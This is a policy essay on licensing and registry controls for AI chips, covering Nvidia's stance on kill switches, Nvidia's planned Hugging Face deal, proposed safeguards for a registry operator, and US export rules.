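By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so fear of a backdoor may not have been the only motive. Still, the Chinese regulator could cite a bill in Congress as a reason for that fear, and if American officials ran a registry that could stop chips in China, the regulator could cite the registry's rules too.

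Nvidia responded on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The company argued that any such control would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also distinguished hardware controls from software features that users choose, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

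Its main historical example was the Clipper chip, the American encryption hardware of the 1990s. The comparison only partly fits. The Clipper scheme kept copies of keys that could decrypt people's messages, so anyone who stole them could have read the messages. Someone who stole a licensing key could stop chips or license forbidden ones, but couldn't use it to read the owner's data. For a hospital that depends on the chips, having them stopped might be worse than having its data read.

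Nvidia's objection to secret controls doesn't apply to a licence with published rules and a known expiry date. Nvidia already sells virtual GPU software that disables CUDA after 24 hours without a licence. But customers choose to buy that software, whereas a registry's licence would be compulsory. An expiring licence is still a kill switch with a delay, and Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure holds if one organisation can refuse to renew the licence.

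### What supporters and critics reply

Petrie and colleagues note that governments could already control AI chips without new hardware, for instance by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy them and ordering those companies to monitor their customers. They argue that rules enforced on the chip could be less intrusive, because the owner wouldn't have to send anyone records of the chip's work. They propose putting the secure processors only in powerful data-centre chips and setting legal limits on the rules. However, this privacy would do little for the owner if the rules themselves were oppressive.

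The blogger Scott Alexander defends a more drastic scheme, Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would eventually let either country halt the chips in data centres at any time. Alexander compares its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He argues that those rules haven't created a police state and that regulating a few large chip companies should be easier. He guesses that chip regulation would go from average strictness among American industries to about the 95th percentile.

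Alexander, who also writes as a doctor, adds that patients often miss prescriptions because of paperwork problems, and that the rules sometimes cause crippling shortages. A registry that failed as often would be a serious problem for anyone whose work depended on AI. The comparison also leaves out Plan A's most controversial feature, which is that chips would run only while both countries allowed it, whereas nobody can deactivate a pill that a patient has already bought. This requirement would stop either country from secretly racing ahead, but either could also threaten to halt the other's data centres in a trade dispute.

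Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it, such as compulsory publication of AI research. A registry has the same weakness, because a new government could abolish the appeals tribunal and keep the hardware. The hardest safeguards to remove are therefore those that the chips enforce, such as a requirement for signatures from several countries.

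Some of Astral Codex Ten's commenters worried more about their own computers. One, who runs old server hardware at home, would accept rules only for machines too powerful for an ordinary 120-volt outlet. An American outlet on a 15-amp circuit supplies at most

120 V × 15 A = 1,800 W,

and an H100 uses up to 700 W, so this would exempt a computer with two of them. A registry could afford that exemption, given that the 2023 proposal for regulating GPUs considered even 16 H100s a minor risk. The limit would have to be reviewed as chips improved, because the same outlet will power a more capable machine every year.

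Another commenter argued that the law often draws arbitrary lines, for example on how many rodent hairs apple butter may contain. Someone replied that nobody pays extra for more rodent hair, whereas chip makers could profit by designing chips just below any threshold. They predicted that regulators would then widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer. Nvidia did design the H20 to fall below US export limits, which supports the first part of this prediction. Requiring the legislature to approve any wider definition would at least make the expansion public.

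### When the chip maker also hosts the models

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has been asking if the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which people obtain AI models, according to an October Reuters report on NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In mid-November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still described the deal as pending and expected to close in the first half of 2027.

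Nvidia already controls several places where a registry check could happen. It makes the chips, signs their firmware and writes CUDA. In December 2025 it also bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers and could be used to block unapproved jobs. If the Hugging Face deal closes, Nvidia will also control a site with more than 3 million models, where a platform could check a model before anyone downloaded it.

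Combining Nvidia and Hugging Face would make a check easier to build. Hugging Face could compute a digest when a developer uploaded a model, and Nvidia's chips could check for the same digest when the model loaded. But if the combined company ran the registry, it could see both who downloaded a model and which chips ran it. It would also judge its own models alongside everyone else's, and Nvidia says it contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026). Delaying a competitor's models would be enough to hurt that competitor, even if the company never refused one.

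Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Those promises address competition between platforms and don't cover a registry. Lilly notes that Hugging Face's chief executive earlier turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia and Hugging Face could safely supply digests and chip identities to a registry, but someone else should decide which models to approve, and chips should accept an approved model wherever its owner obtained it.

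### Rules for any operator

Whoever runs the registry, its founding law should include the following rules. The periods and amounts are suggestions.

1. **Published criteria.** The registry publishes its tests, the results a model needs to pass, and a deadline for decisions, such as 30 days. It can keep individual test questions secret so that developers don't train models to answer them.

2. **Separate decisions and signatures.** The officials who evaluate a model hold no signing keys. The signers check that the right officials approved the right digest and followed the procedure, but have no say in whether the model is safe. If they refuse to sign, they publish the reason.

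3. **Notice and appeal.** The registry gives 30 days' notice, with reasons, before it revokes a licence or approval. The owner can appeal to a tribunal outside the registry and keep running in the meantime. Failing to renew a licence counts as revoking it. Otherwise, a registry that issued seven-day licences could shut down a company within a week by not answering its requests.

4. **Emergencies that end.** With a second official's agreement, the 24-hour suspension described earlier can run for up to 14 days. Only the tribunal can extend it further. The signing system restores the approval automatically when the time runs out, and officials can't suspend the model again on the same evidence.

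5. **Independent audits.** Auditors whom the registry neither chooses nor pays examine a random sample of decisions every year. If 5% of decisions broke the rules, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditors also publish how long applicants from each country waited and how often the tribunal overturned a refusal, which would help reveal discrimination.

6. **Disclosure of breaches.** The registry tells affected owners within 24 hours of discovering a breach and the public within three days. If its first explanation turns out to be wrong, it corrects the record just as quickly.

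7. **Liability for wrongful refusal.** An owner who wins an appeal receives compensation for lost computing time. If chips rent for $2 an hour, stopping 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day. The law has to allow such claims explicitly, because governments are often immune from them. A fund financed by licence fees should pay, since officials who feared for their own budget might approve dangerous models to avoid claims.

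8. **A plan for closure.** The law names a successor and sets aside enough money to keep the service running for two years. It also says what chips will do if no successor takes over, such as continuing under minimal rules. The root key holders would sign that instruction only at closure, because a thief who found it signed in advance could free every chip from the checks.

These rules would slow the registry down, and the 30-day notice would give a dishonest owner time to copy a model elsewhere or finish a training run. The emergency procedure is meant for such cases, but officials will be tempted to use it routinely. The auditors should therefore report how many emergency suspensions the tribunal later found unjustified.

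### What existing law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in a database before putting them on the market. Each entry includes the system's status, for example whether the company has recalled it. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most capable models to register with the state. Neither law requires a chip or server to check a registry before it runs a model.

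The US export rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). If the final user has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter instead sends the Commerce Department a monthly report listing the companies involved, the destination, the date, and the type and number of chips. These reports could help fill a compute registry, but they don't have to include serial numbers, so officials couldn't use them to identify a particular chip.

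The rule's threshold for data centres that serve companies based in China and certain other countries, mentioned earlier, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those without a licence by then risk losing access to future exports, but their existing chips won't stop working on that date.

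The rule took effect two months before the deadline for public comments, and the Commerce Department can tell an individual company that it needs a licence. American export regulations offer some protection by normally giving an applicant 20 days to respond when the department intends to refuse a licence. That may be enough for a shipment that hasn't left the warehouse. But a company whose chips depended on a seven-day licence could lose its computing power almost two weeks before the 20 days were up, unless the law kept the licence in force until the company had been heard.
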